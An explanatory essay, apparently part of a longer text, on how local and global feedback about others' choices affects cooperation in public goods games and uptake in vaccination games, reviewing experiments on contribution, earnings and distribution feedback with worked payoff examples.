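# How local and global feedback about others' choices affects cooperation and vaccination in repeated games

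## What do players choose, and what can feedback show them?

A public goods game is an economic experiment in which each player receives some money and splits it between a private account and a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put nothing in. A vaccination game is an experiment or mathematical model in which each player either pays a sure cost for protection against an infectious disease or saves the cost and risks infection. The risk falls as more of the other players protect themselves. Both games are social dilemmas because the choices that are best for each individual leave the group worse off than it could be. Players in both games are tempted to free-ride, which means benefiting from others' contributions or vaccinations without bearing the cost.

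People usually play these games for several rounds and get feedback between rounds, which is information about what the others did. Local feedback covers only the players someone is linked to or has met, while global feedback covers everyone in the game. Either kind can show choices, averages, earnings or infections. A health agency makes a similar choice when it decides whether to publish the vaccination rate for each neighbourhood or for the whole country.

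Applying findings from the cooperation game to the vaccination game, or vice versa, is risky because their payoffs differ, even though the games look very similar.

### The linear public goods game

For concreteness, take the version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, ran in Zurich. Four players have 20 tokens each. If player $i$ puts $g_i$ tokens into the pool, that player earns

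$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4).$$

The number 0.4 is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount a player gets back from each token they put into the pool. Multiplying the pool by 1.6 and splitting it equally among four players gives the same return. The game is "linear" because each token earns the same return no matter how many are already in the pool.

Suppose for simplicity that everyone gives either everything or nothing. One round then looks like this for a single player:

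| Other players who give all 20 | Earnings from keeping 20 | Earnings from giving 20 | Cost of giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 | 28 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 44 | 32 | 12 |

Each player earns 32 if all four give everything and 20 if nobody gives. Full giving is the best joint outcome, but in every row a player earns 12 more by keeping the tokens than by giving them. In the bottom row, a lone free-rider among three full contributors earns 44, while the other three earn 24 each. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, an experiment with the same parameters, also works through this case.

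Each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including the giver. The giver therefore loses 0.6, the other three gain 1.2 in total, and the group gains 0.6. Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, write the marginal per capita return (MPCR) as $a/n$, where $a$ is the multiplier and $n$ the group size, and state the condition for a dilemma as $1 < a < n$. That puts the MPCR between $1/n$ and 1. If it were above 1, players would gain individually by giving, and if it were below $1/n$, giving would reduce the group's total.

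If the marginal per capita return (MPCR) stays the same, full cooperation earns each player more in a larger group, but a player loses the same amount by giving a token. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* describes games in groups of 10 and of 100 with an MPCR of 0.3, meaning that each token given returns 0.3 tokens to every player. If everyone gives all 20 tokens, each player earns 60 tokens in the small group and 600 in the large one. In both groups, the giver loses 0.7 tokens for each token given.

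If a group knows it will play exactly ten rounds, a player who cares only about money has no reason to give in round ten, because nothing comes after it. If everyone expects that, such a player has no reason to give in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. But this argument holds only if every player is selfish and sure that all the others are too. Fischbacher and colleagues point out in a footnote that a selfish player may benefit from giving something if he or she expects to be playing with a conditional cooperator, someone who gives more when others give more.

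### The vaccination game

Let $c_v$ be the cost of vaccination, $c_i$ the cost of infection, and $x(V)$ the probability that an unvaccinated player catches the disease when a share $V$ of the population has vaccinated. A player who cares only about expected cost, and who trusts the vaccine to work perfectly, follows a short rule: vaccinate if

$$c_v < x(V)\,c_i.$$

The function $x(V)$ falls as $V$ rises and reaches zero before everyone has vaccinated. The value of $V$ at which it reaches zero is the herd immunity threshold.

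The threshold follows from one number, $R_0$, the number of people whom a single case infects on average when nobody is immune. If a share $V$ of the population is immune and people mix at random, a share $V$ of those would-be infections land on immune people, so each case produces only $R_0(1-V)$ new ones. An outbreak shrinks when that is below 1. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for $V$ gives

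$$V_{hit} = 1 - \frac{1}{R_0}.$$

With an $R_0$ of 3, the herd immunity threshold is two-thirds, or about 67%. Institut Pasteur's *How can we reach a level of herd immunity* gives this figure for COVID-19 in France, where researchers had estimated $R_0$ at 3 before the first lockdown. Fine, Eames and Heymann note in *Herd immunity* (2011) that some authors use "herd immunity" for the share of people who are immune, others for the threshold, and others for a pattern of immunity that keeps a new infection out. Here it means the protection that unvaccinated people have once enough others are immune.

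Self-interested people won't reach the threshold, because as coverage approaches it, the risk of infection approaches zero while the cost of the vaccine stays the same. At some point short of the threshold the two are equal, and after that the next person is better off without the vaccine. That point is the Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own choice. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* similarly argues that coverage above the threshold can't be an equilibrium if the vaccine carries any risk, because a few people could always do better by not vaccinating.

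Xin, Gerberry and Just (2018), in *Open-minded imitation can achieve near-optimal vaccination coverage*, supply the mathematics for a disease that sweeps through a large, evenly mixed population once a season. Below the threshold, the infection probability solves

$$1 - x = e^{-R_0(1-V)x}.$$

With an $R_0$ of 3, an unvaccinated person's risk of infection is 94% if nobody vaccinates, 73% at 40% coverage, 31% at 60% and 9% at 65%. In their simulations, Xin and colleagues set the payoff at $-1$ for vaccination and $-12$ for infection, so people are indifferent between vaccinating and not when the risk is one in twelve. Putting $x = 1/12$ into the equation gives an equilibrium coverage of 65.2%.

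Equilibrium coverage is only 1.5 percentage points below the threshold, but closing that gap would cut the total cost by a third. At the equilibrium, everyone bears an expected cost of 1, either from the vaccine or from the risk of infection. At the threshold, the two-thirds who are vaccinated bear a cost of 1 and the rest bear none, so the average is 0.67.

Why doesn't anyone supply that sliver? The average cost across the population is

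$$PC(V) = c_v V + c_i(1-V)\,x(V),$$

and its slope is $c_v - c_i x + c_i(1-V)\,x'(V)$. At the equilibrium the first two terms cancel, since that is what being indifferent means. What remains is the effect of one more vaccination on the infection risk of everybody still unvaccinated. It is negative, so more vaccination would lower the total, but the person deciding doesn't receive that saving. Xin and colleagues prove that the equilibrium lies below the social optimum whenever the vaccine is worth taking in a wholly unvaccinated population. They also prove that the optimum coincides with the herd immunity threshold as long as infection costs at least as much as vaccination.

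The gap in coverage can be much wider under other assumptions. Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003), in *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy*, modelled vaccination ahead of a bioterrorist smallpox attack, when people could also wait and get the vaccine afterwards. Coverage was 19% at the self-interested equilibrium and 47% at the group optimum, and the shortfall raised expected deaths by 54%. Even the optimum was well below the herd immunity threshold, which is 80% for the $R_0$ of 5 that they assumed. They put the chance of an attack at only 1%, so raising coverage beyond 47% would on average have caused more deaths from vaccine complications than it prevented from smallpox.

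### What others' choices change

Laboratory versions shrink the population to a handful of people, which makes the contrast with the public goods game easy to see. In the game of Lim and Zhang (2020), in *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, eight players each decided whether to buy protection for 5 units. In one version $R_0$ was 2, so four protected players were enough for herd immunity, and infection cost 40 units. One player's position was this:

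| Others who buy protection | Infection risk without it | Expected loss without it | Net gain from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 42.9% | 17.1 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 20% | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 to 7 | 0% | 0 | −5.0 |

(The risks come from a formula for a disease that persists in the population, so they differ from those of a single seasonal outbreak. Both kinds of risk reach zero at the same threshold.)

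The last column of the public goods table is 12 in every row, but here it falls with each additional protected player and eventually becomes negative. A self-interested player in the public goods game can therefore ignore what the others will do. In the vaccination game the same player wants to know, because buying protection is the better choice only if three or fewer of the others buy it. No single choice can be right for everyone. If all eight players bought protection, or if none did, any one of them would have done better by switching. Lim and Zhang predict that players in this version will randomise, each buying with a probability of 0.52.

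The prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which betraying the other gives the higher payoff whatever the other does, fits the public goods game better than it fits vaccination, though writers on vaccination, including Bauch and colleagues, often make the comparison. *Epidemic prevalence information on social networks mediates emergent collective outcomes* (2017) explains how the game between two potential vaccinators depends on the ranking of their payoffs. It can be Hawk-Dove, in which each player wants to do the opposite of the other, if the worst outcome is that neither vaccinates, or a prisoner's dilemma if the worst outcome is to be the only one who vaccinates. The ranking can also shift as an epidemic develops. A 2026 review, *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, likewise treats the type of game as varying with the disease, the vaccine and social norms. In Lim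 and Zhang's low-stakes version, cutting the cost of infection to 8 units is enough to change the game, because the expected loss never exceeds 4 and buying protection for 5 is a bad deal whatever the others do.

If players vaccinate less after learning that many others vaccinated, self-interest alone can explain it, provided they expect the others to do roughly the same in the next round. This expectation matters because the feedback describes the last round, but the payoff depends on the next one. If players vaccinate more after such news, something has outweighed the material incentive.

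In the linear public goods game, any response needs an explanation of the second kind. Some players may care about fairness and be willing to give as long as others do. High contributions may also change a player's idea of what is normal or expected. Players who haven't yet worked out that keeping tokens earns them the most may learn this by watching who earns most. Players may also give strategically, since giving can be profitable in a repeated game even for selfish players.

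A player may give strategically, because an extra token can return more than it costs if the others respond to it. Suppose each of the other three players gives whatever the rest of the group gave on average in the previous round. An extra token costs you 1 and returns 0.4 at once. In the next round, each of the three gives a third of a token more because the average they saw rose by that much. This adds one token to the pool and returns another 0.4 to you. By the round after that, you have gone back to your old level, but the three are still responding to one another, and their extra two-thirds of a token returns 0.27, for a total of 1.07. The same gift loses money if fewer than two rounds remain after it.

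The contrast between the games depends on the public goods game being linear. If each additional token in the pool did less good than the last, a player's contribution would add less the more others gave, and the game would start to resemble the vaccination game. Lim and Zhang describe their game as a nonlinear public goods game.

### What feedback can contain

Three questions sort most of the feedback that experimenters use: whom it covers, how finely it is broken down, and what it is about.

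Local and global feedback differ in which players they cover. *Using smartphones to study vaccination decisions in the wild* (Girardini, Stopczynski and colleagues, 2024) describes a smartphone-based vaccination game in which local feedback gave the percentages of infected, vaccinated and susceptible players among those a participant had physically met the day before. Global feedback gave the same percentages for all players. Many public goods experiments can't make this distinction because the groups are so small that everyone observes everyone. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) covers 122 treatments from 71 public goods studies, with an average group size of 5.6. It codes whether players saw the group's aggregate choice, each member's choice, each member's payoff or their own payoff, but these codes don't separate feedback about neighbours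 from feedback about the population.

Feedback also varies in how much detail it gives. If the other three players in a four-player group gave 20, 20 and 5 tokens, aggregate feedback reports a total of 45 or an average of 15, the same as if each had given 15. Feedback on the distribution shows that two players gave 20 and one gave 5, but not which player gave which amount. Individual feedback lists each player's choice separately, and if the labels stay the same from round to round, players can see whether the one who gave 5 does it again. In a vaccination game, the choice is yes or no, so anyone who knows the vaccination rate and the size of the group already knows the distribution, and individual feedback adds only who made which choice.

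The third question is whether players see choices, earnings or infections. In a public goods game with equal endowments, players can calculate everyone's earnings from a list of contributions. Showing them the earnings adds no new information, but it makes it obvious that whoever gave least earned most. Players can also work out the group's total contribution from their own earnings. For example, a player who gave 20 tokens and earned 24 can divide 24 by 0.4 and conclude that the pool held 60. This is possible even in a condition with "no feedback" except one's own payoff, and by Fiala and Suetens's count, about 87% of the public goods treatments showed players their own payoff.

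Earnings are a much poorer guide in a vaccination game. At the seasonal equilibrium above, where vaccination costs 1 and infection costs 12, vaccinated and unvaccinated people do equally well on average. But only one in twelve unvaccinated people is infected and loses 12, while the rest lose nothing. A player who looks at one unvaccinated neighbour will therefore usually see someone who did better than vaccinated people did. Infection reports have the opposite bias because they draw attention to the cases where not vaccinating turned out badly.

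### What else changes with scope

An experimenter who switches players from local to global feedback seems to be changing one thing, but several others move with it.

One difference between local and global feedback is noise. Suppose that 60% of a large population has vaccinated and that a player sees five contacts drawn at random. There is a 32% chance that at most two of the five are vaccinated, which would suggest coverage of 40% or less. With an $R_0$ of 3, an unvaccinated player's risk of infection is 31% at the true coverage but at least 73% at the coverage the sample suggests. A report on 500 people drawn at random would hardly ever be off by more than a few percentage points. Players with local feedback may therefore behave differently even if they all reason in the same way, because they happen to see different samples.

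But a player's contacts aren't always a random sample of the population, and when they aren't, local information can be more useful. Fine, Eames and Heymann describe indirect protection as depending on both the presence and the proximity of immune people. A national vaccination rate of 70% does little to protect someone whose contacts are mostly unvaccinated. The value of local feedback therefore depends on how the game computes infection. If everyone faces the same risk whatever their contacts do, local feedback is only a small sample of the global figure, but if the disease passes only between contacts, it describes the people who could infect the player. Similarly, in public goods games where a player's earnings depend only on linked neighbours, feedback about the rest of the population describes people whose choices don't directly affect those earnings.

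Scope also affects how much influence a player has over the people observing. In a population of 500, one person's vaccination moves the global rate by 0.2 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. If an observer sees only the rate among their own ten contacts, one contact's vaccination moves it by ten points. The gift in the calculation above was profitable only because the other three players could see the average rise and would meet the giver again. Some designs deliberately remove this motive. Lim and Zhang shuffled their participants into new groups after every round, so nobody could count on being repaid by the same people.

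### Being told, and what one is told

Finally, experiments can measure two different effects of feedback. The effect of disclosure is the difference in behaviour between players who receive a kind of feedback and players who don't. The response to content is how the behaviour of players who receive feedback varies with what it shows. In *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014) found that people in a computerised vaccination game were less likely to vaccinate after seeing a higher vaccination rate in the previous round. This response to content doesn't by itself establish whether showing people the rate raised or lowered vaccination overall.

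The response to content and the effect of disclosure can have opposite signs. Suppose 50% of players vaccinate without feedback, 35% after a report of 20% coverage, and 45% after a report of 60% coverage. The response to content is positive because players vaccinate more when reported coverage is higher, but the effect of disclosure is negative because both reports lead to less vaccination than no feedback. A researcher who compared only the players who received feedback would recommend publicising high vaccination rates, even though this would reduce vaccination compared with saying nothing.

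The response to the content of feedback is also hard to measure, because in a repeated game the players produce that content themselves. A group that happens to include several generous people will contribute a lot in one round, which the feedback will show, and contribute a lot in the next, even if nobody reads the feedback. An experimenter therefore has to control what players see, or at least separate its effect from what the same people would have done anyway. To measure the effect of disclosure, the experimenter only has to assign players at random to receive feedback or not.

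Girardini and colleagues found that players had lower odds of vaccinating in the rounds with global feedback than in the earlier rounds without any feedback about others (odds ratio 0.64). But among players who had put off the decision past the first day of a round, vaccination was more likely when the daily report showed more susceptible people (those still open to infection), and this positive association was stronger under global feedback than under local feedback. The negative association is less certain, because every participant went through the conditions in the same order and interest in the game was fading by the time global feedback was introduced.

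## Does it matter whether players see contributions, averages or earnings?

Local feedback can list what each neighbour did, but global feedback in a population of hundreds usually has to be a total or an average, because nobody will read through hundreds of choices. A difference between their effects may therefore come from the format of the feedback instead of its scope. Experiments that give all players feedback about their own group, and vary only the kind of feedback, help show how much the format matters by itself.

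Players seem to give slightly more when they see each member's contribution, and less when they see what the others earned. But most of the controlled experiments are small, and the feedback format may affect the spread of contributions more than the average.

### Comparing one study with another

Fiala and Suetens have the most data, with 5,565 participants in 122 treatments, each a version of an experiment with its own rules and feedback. In all the experiments, participants were paid according to their decisions, stayed in the same group and could not communicate. On average, they gave 40% of their endowment. They gave 35% in treatments that showed each member's earnings and 41% in those that didn't.

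These raw averages mix up several things, since treatments that show earnings often list contributions too. Fiala and Suetens therefore ran a regression that estimates the difference associated with each kind of feedback while adjusting for the other kinds, the marginal per capita return (MPCR) and the group size. It gives these differences in the share of the endowment contributed, in percentage points:

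| Feedback shown | All treatments | MPCR below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's contribution | +6 | +6 |
| Each member's earnings | −12 | −18 |
| Group total or average | −2 | 0 |
| Own earnings | +4 | +2 |

Only the first two rows are clearly distinguishable from chance, and the 6 points in the right-hand column are borderline. That column leaves out 12 treatments with an unusually high MPCR. In those treatments, lists of contributions and of earnings mostly appeared together, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression.

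The regression mostly compares players who read the group's total on the screen with players who could calculate it. Most treatments show players their own earnings, from which they can work out the total, and treatments that don't report a total are more likely to list every member's contribution. So although the figures for totals and averages are close to zero, players might still behave differently if they had no idea what the group gave.

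Fiala and Suetens say that showing earnings causes the drop of 12 points, but nearly all of their evidence compares one study with another. Of the 113 treatments in the main regression, 107 come from studies that didn't vary the feedback. Such studies can differ in other ways. For example, the games lasted between 4 and 50 rounds, and contributions usually decline as a game goes on. If the studies that showed earnings ran longer, their average contributions would be lower even if seeing earnings had no effect, and the regression doesn't adjust for the number of rounds. An experimenter who randomly assigns players to different feedback avoids this problem, because both conditions have the same rules and a generous player is equally likely to end up in either.

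There are two more reasons to be cautious about the estimate for earnings feedback. Before the adjustment for the MPCR, it is −7 points and not statistically significant. Adjusting for that one feature of the studies changes it to −12, so adjusting for another might well change it again. Also, only 11% of the treatments, or about 13, showed each member's earnings.

However, Fiala and Suetens report that earnings feedback made no difference in the first round, before participants had seen any (−0.02 percentage points). If the studies that showed earnings had recruited stingier participants, those participants should have given less from the start. This check can't rule out differences between studies that only matter later, such as the number of rounds, but it does rule out many others. The result also holds in a test for publication bias. Journals may prefer experiments that find a striking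 effect of feedback, but the estimate is still −11 points without the studies that set out to vary feedback.

Fiala and Suetens found the same pattern in 50 treatments of oligopoly games, where players act as competing firms and cooperate by keeping prices high or output low. Players who saw each other's profits cooperated less.

### Earnings instead of contributions

*Feedback, punishment and cooperation in public good experiments* (Nikiforakis, 2010) compared earnings feedback with contribution feedback in a game where players could punish each other. An earlier version, *Contribution and Payoff Feedback in Public Good Experiments with Punishment*, describes a test with 48 students at Royal Holloway, University of London. They played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 units each per round and a marginal per capita return of 0.4. After contributing, all players learned the group's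 total and their own earnings. Six groups also saw what each member had given, while the other six saw what each member had earned. Players could then pay 1 unit to take 2 units from someone else. Player labels changed every round, so nobody could follow one player over time.

The two lists contain the same information, because players who know the group's total can calculate either list from the other. A player who did this arithmetic would have no reason to behave differently in the two conditions.

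But the students did behave differently. In the first round, contributions didn't differ significantly between the two conditions. They stayed at about half the endowment when players saw contributions. When players saw earnings, contributions fell steadily after the second round, about as fast as in an earlier experiment where players couldn't punish. Nikiforakis gives the example of two groups that started with similar contributions and amounts of punishment. In the group that saw contributions, everyone gave all 20 units in rounds three and ten. The group that saw earnings gave an average of 12.25 units in round three and 0.5 in round ten.

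That pair is the most dramatic example. With six groups in each condition, the overall difference is significant only at the 10% level, and only after round five. Players also punished somewhat less often when they saw earnings, which may explain part of the decline.

It's less clear whether earnings feedback left players poorer. The earlier version found no significant difference in earnings between the conditions, while the 2010 article reports lower efficiency under earnings feedback. A group that contributes more may end up no richer if it also punishes more. With these parameters, each unit contributed raises the group's earnings by 0.6 units, but each unit spent on punishment lowers them by 3, counting both the punisher's cost and the victim's loss. One unit spent on punishment therefore cancels the gain from five units of contributions.

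Bigoni and Suetens (2012), in *Feedback and dynamics in public good experiments*, also found lower contributions with earnings feedback than with contribution feedback. Two controlled experiments have therefore found an effect in the same direction as Fiala and Suetens's estimate.

The experiments fit Fiala and Suetens's estimates less well when players see earnings on top of the feedback they would get anyway. *Ignorance is not always Bliss*, the 2010 version of the study by Bigoni and Suetens, reports that contributions declined more slowly when players received information about contributions and earnings in addition to aggregate feedback. According to Croson (2001), in *Feedback in Voluntary Contribution Mechanisms*, some participants in Weimann's (1994) *Individual Behavior in a Free Riding Experiment* saw each member's contribution and earnings while others saw only the total, and the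 average contribution was the same. On Fiala and Suetens's estimates, showing both lists should lower contributions by about 6 points compared with showing neither (plus 6 for the contributions, minus 12 for the earnings). A small experiment could easily miss a 6-point gap, but the slower decline in Bigoni and Suetens's study is the opposite of what the estimates predict.

### Individual contributions instead of a total

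Croson's own experiment compares a list of contributions with a total and leaves out earnings. The motivation was a claim by the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz that members of a team shirk less when others can see how much each of them does. Croson recruited 48 students at the University of Arizona and put them in fixed groups of four with 25 tokens per round and an MPCR of 0.5. In six groups, players learned only the other three players' total contribution. In the other six, they also saw the three individual amounts, sorted from lowest to highest so that they couldn't tell who had given what. After ten rounds, Croson surprised the players by announcing there was time for another ten.

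| | Total only | Individual contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, rounds 1–10 | 10.6 tokens | 11.0 tokens |
| Average contribution, rounds 11–20 | 7.3 tokens | 10.8 tokens |
| Share giving nothing, rounds 1–10 | 6% | 31% |
| Share giving nothing, rounds 11–20 | 8% | 38% |
| Share giving all 25, rounds 1–10 | 21% | 28% |
| Share giving all 25, rounds 11–20 | 10% | 30% |

Over all 20 rounds, average contributions in Croson's data differ between formats by 1.9 tokens, or 8% of the endowment, which is slightly more than the 6 points that Fiala and Suetens estimate. The difference isn't statistically significant, but twelve groups are too few to tell a difference of this size from zero. Croson's conclusion that the format makes no difference to average contributions therefore seems too strong.

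The split between free-riders and full contributors is much more striking. In the first round, 8% of players gave nothing in each condition. By the tenth round, 63% gave nothing with individual feedback, compared with 13% when players saw only the total. But some groups with individual feedback contributed fully in all but the last few rounds. The extra variation was mainly between groups, and Croson suggests that each group developed its own norm. A company that gave its teams individual feedback might get the same average output but a wider gap between its best and worst teams.

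Croson's tests overstate the certainty of these differences because they treat each group's ten rounds as ten separate observations. A group that gives generously in one round tends to do so in the next, so six groups provide much less evidence than 60 independent observations would. This problem affects both the difference in variance and the difference in averages in rounds 11–20, which Croson reports as significant.

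Croson also describes a 1991 experiment in which Jane Sell and Rick Wilson compared three conditions. Some players saw each member's contribution, some saw the group total and some learned nothing about the results until all ten rounds were over. Sell and Wilson labelled the members, so players with individual feedback could track one another from round to round. These players contributed about as much over the whole game as those who saw only the total, but they gave more in the last five rounds. Croson fairly calls the choice of those five rounds somewhat arbitrary, but the gap in average contributions in Croson's own data also opened up late. Perhaps a list of contributions does little at first and then slows the decline, though neither experiment was designed to test that.

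### The same facts on a fuller screen

Nikiforakis found that two lists containing the same information can lead to different behaviour. A more recent experiment suggests that adding even a little redundant information may matter. In *The signaling role of feedback in the repeated public goods game*, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024) had 96 students at Hubei University of Economics play 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. All players saw their own contribution, the group total and their own earnings. Half of them also saw how many tokens they had kept, how much the other three had given and a record of all earlier rounds. Players without this extra information could have calculated the first two by subtraction and kept the record themselves.

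Players whose screens showed more information gave 20.5% of their endowment, compared with 14.7% for players who saw less (p ≈ 0.06). Liu, Tsai and their colleagues attribute the difference to signalling, in which players give more when they expect other players to notice.

However, the gap already existed in the first round, before anyone had received feedback, when the averages were 27.7% and 21.3%. Both averages then fell at about the same rate, to about 7%. Signalling could explain this pattern if players knew from the beginning what everyone's screen would show. But it is also a serious possibility, with a p-value of 0.06, that the more generous students got the fuller screen by chance.

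*Information defaults in repeated public good provision* (Liu, Sonntag and Zizzo, 2020) reports an experiment at Newcastle University in which 240 participants in groups of four could choose each round whether to see their group's average and total contribution. The default was to see this information for half the participants and not to see it for the other half. Seeing it was free for some, cost others 2 units (a tenth of the endowment) and earned others 2 units. Nearly everyone chose to see it when it was free or earned them units, and about a third did when they had to pay.

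Contributions fell more slowly when the information was hidden by default, whatever its price. When the information was free, nearly all players saw it under either default, so the difference in contributions can't come mainly from what they had read. Liu, Sonntag and Zizzo attribute it to players' beliefs about how much the others would give.

Their survey of earlier work lists three studies in which information about others raised contributions, four in which it had no effect and three in which it lowered them. This tally is hard to interpret because the studies made different comparisons. They count Nikiforakis's experiment as a positive result, for example, although players in both of its conditions learned what the others had done. They list Sell and Wilson's experiment as a null result, which holds for individual feedback compared with the total over all ten rounds.

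### One contribution chosen from the group

In the studies discussed so far, players learned either about everyone in the group or about the group's total. In *Designing Feedback in Voluntary Contribution Games* (Irlenbusch, Rilke and Walkowitz, 2018), players saw just one contribution per round. This is closer to local feedback, where a person sees a few people and has to guess whether they are typical.

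In the first of two experiments, 280 participants played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. After each round, everyone in a group saw the same single contribution, which was the highest in the group, the lowest or one drawn at random, depending on the condition. For example, if the four members gave 20, 12, 8 and 0 tokens, the average was 10, but players would see 20 in the highest-contribution condition and 0 in the lowest. In half of the conditions, the experimenters told players how the number was picked. In the others, they said only that it was one person's contribution.

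When players didn't know the rule for choosing which contribution they were shown, those who saw the highest gave more than those who saw a random one, and those who saw the lowest gave less. Which contribution they saw made no difference to how much they gave when they knew the rule.

This is some of the best evidence on how players respond to the content of feedback. That response is usually hard to measure because generous groups produce generous feedback, but here the selection rule raised or lowered the reported number regardless of how generous the group was. Players followed the number when they could mistake it for a typical contribution, and they seem to have discounted it when they knew it was an extreme.

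In the second experiment, each group had a leader who contributed nothing, earned 0.4 units for every unit the others gave, and chose what the group would see. In 35 of the 47 groups, the leader picked the highest contribution, and about half of those leaders also told the group how they had picked it. Contributions were no higher in the groups whose leaders kept this secret. Players in these groups knew that the leader had a choice, and they probably suspected that the number they saw was unusually high. An organisation that publicises its most generous donors may have the same problem, because readers can guess why it chose them.

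### Groups of 100 and 1,000

Almost all of these experiments used groups of four, which are small enough to list each player's contribution. In a large group, the closest practical equivalent is a distribution, which reports how many players gave each amount. Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019), in *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, compared showing players the average with showing them the distribution in groups of about 100. They also ran one game with about 1,000 players, ten times as many as the largest public goods group they could find in earlier work.

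The Spanish volunteers played online, with one round per day for 14 days. They knew only that the game would last at most 20 days, so they couldn't plan for a final round. Each day they received 10 points and gave 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of them to the pool. Every point given returned 0.1 points to each player in the groups of 100 and 0.01 in the group of 1,000, so full cooperation would earn each player 100 points a day in either case. But players lost slightly more by giving in the larger group, 0.99 points for each point given instead of 0.9.

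Average contributions were practically the same in groups of 100 and 1,000 players throughout the game. They started at a little under half the endowment, rose slightly for a few rounds and then declined, more slowly than in typical experiments with small groups. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply laboratory results to whole populations, but it doesn't show whether contributions differ between groups of 4 and groups of 100.

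The experiment compared types of feedback across five groups of 100. One group saw a graph of the average contribution in past rounds, as did the group of 1,000. Two saw the distribution of the previous day's contributions instead, and two saw both. Everyone also saw their own contribution and earnings.

Average contributions differed little between the conditions. But in both groups that saw only the distribution, most contributions were either 0 or 10 by the sixth round, while in the groups that saw only the average, contributions clustered around the middle.

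Pereda and colleagues also counted the players who gave at least 8 points in every round and those who never gave more than 2:

| Feedback | Players who started | Always gave 8 or more | Never gave more than 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, small group | 92 | 9% | 15% |
| Average, large group | 933 | 9% | 13% |
| Distribution, June | 96 | 21% | 7% |
| Distribution, September | 80 | 15% | 13% |
| Both, June | 88 | 18% | 4% |
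| Both, September | 82 | 10% | 14% |

Consistently generous players were more common in the groups that saw only the distribution, but even there most players varied their contributions. Across all six groups, only about 17% of players made the same choice in at least 80% of the rounds, so players kept moving between the two camps. In each group, between 46% and 64% of players made choices that weren't significantly correlated with the group's average or with either of its two most common contributions.

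This result resembles Croson's only loosely. More detailed feedback went with more extreme contributions in both experiments, but Croson's extra variation was mainly between groups, while the split here was within a single large group. Croson's players also saw the total alongside the individual amounts, whereas in the groups of 100 the split appeared only when the average was missing. When players saw both kinds of feedback, contributions gathered around 60–80% of the endowment.

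Nor does the split have a direct counterpart in a vaccination game, where players can only choose between yes and no.

Part of the effect may also come from how the feedback was presented. The average appeared as a graph of all past rounds, while the distribution was described in words and only for the last round. Players who saw the distribution could have calculated the average themselves, so they lacked only a single number that stood out and perhaps a sense of the trend.

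Dropout is a smaller worry, because those who left had mostly given about as much as those who stayed. By the final round, about 18% of participants had left or had been absent from the start.

The more serious limitation is that members of a group influence one another, so each group of 100 is in effect one observation, and each kind of feedback has only two. The two groups that saw both the average and the distribution differed considerably, even though they had the same rules and feedback. The June group gave more than the groups that saw only the average, and its contributions looked much like those in the groups that saw only the distribution. The September group's average was closer to that of the average-only groups, and its distribution lay about midway between the other two conditions. Chance events in the first few days may have been enough to cause the difference. The two groups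 that saw only the distribution resembled each other, as did the two that saw only the average, so the split between giving everything and giving nothing is less likely to have been an accident.

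## Why do contributions change after feedback?

Suppose a player in the four-player game gives 12 of 20 tokens and then learns that the others gave 16, 8 and 0. The pool returns 14.4 tokens to each player, so this player earns 22.4 and the one who gave nothing earns 34.4. The player's next contribution depends on which of these numbers they care about.

A conditional cooperator moves towards the others' average of 8. Someone who copies high earners sees earnings of 34.4 and gives nothing. Someone who learns only from their own earnings compares 22.4 with what they earned in the previous round. A player who gives to encourage the others to give more later might stay at 12 or go higher while enough rounds remain.

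All four explanations can produce the decline in contributions that experimenters usually see. Even signalling can produce it, because signals become less useful as the game nears its end. Experimenters have to change what players see, whom they play with or how well they understand the game to tell the explanations apart.

### Matching what others give

Fischbacher and colleagues measured conditional cooperation with the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in every possible situation. Each of their 44 students first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table stating how much they would give for each whole-number average the other three group members might give, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each group, one randomly chosen member gave according to their table, and the other three gave their ordinary contributions. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens,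 the fourth gave the amount they had entered for an average of 6.

Any entry could cost a student real money. The students played only once and got no feedback, so they had no later rounds to influence and no earnings to learn from or copy. If a student's entries rise with the others' average contribution, the student either wants to give more when others do or has misunderstood the game.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used the same method with 140 students and found a similar mix of types:

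| How the student filled in the table | Fischbacher and colleagues | Fischbacher and Gächter |
|---|---|---|
| Gives more when others give more | 50% | 55% |
| Always gives nothing | 30% | 23% |
| Gives more up to a point, then less | 14% | 12% |
| Other patterns | 7% | 10% |

Most conditional cooperators don't match the others fully. In the first experiment, four of the 22 entered exactly what the others gave, and only 12% of the group's entries were higher than that. This shortfall is enough to make contributions fall round after round, even if nobody is a free-rider or becomes less willing to cooperate. If everyone gives 10 tokens in the first round and then 80% of the previous round's average, contributions fall to 8, 6.4 and 5.1 tokens over the next three rounds and reach 1.3 by the tenth.

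A single free-rider can also drive down contributions among players who perfectly match the average of what others gave in the previous round. In a group with three such matchers and one player who always gives nothing, each matcher sees an average of two-thirds of what the matchers gave. If the matchers start at 10, their contributions fall to 6.7, 4.4 and then 3.0.

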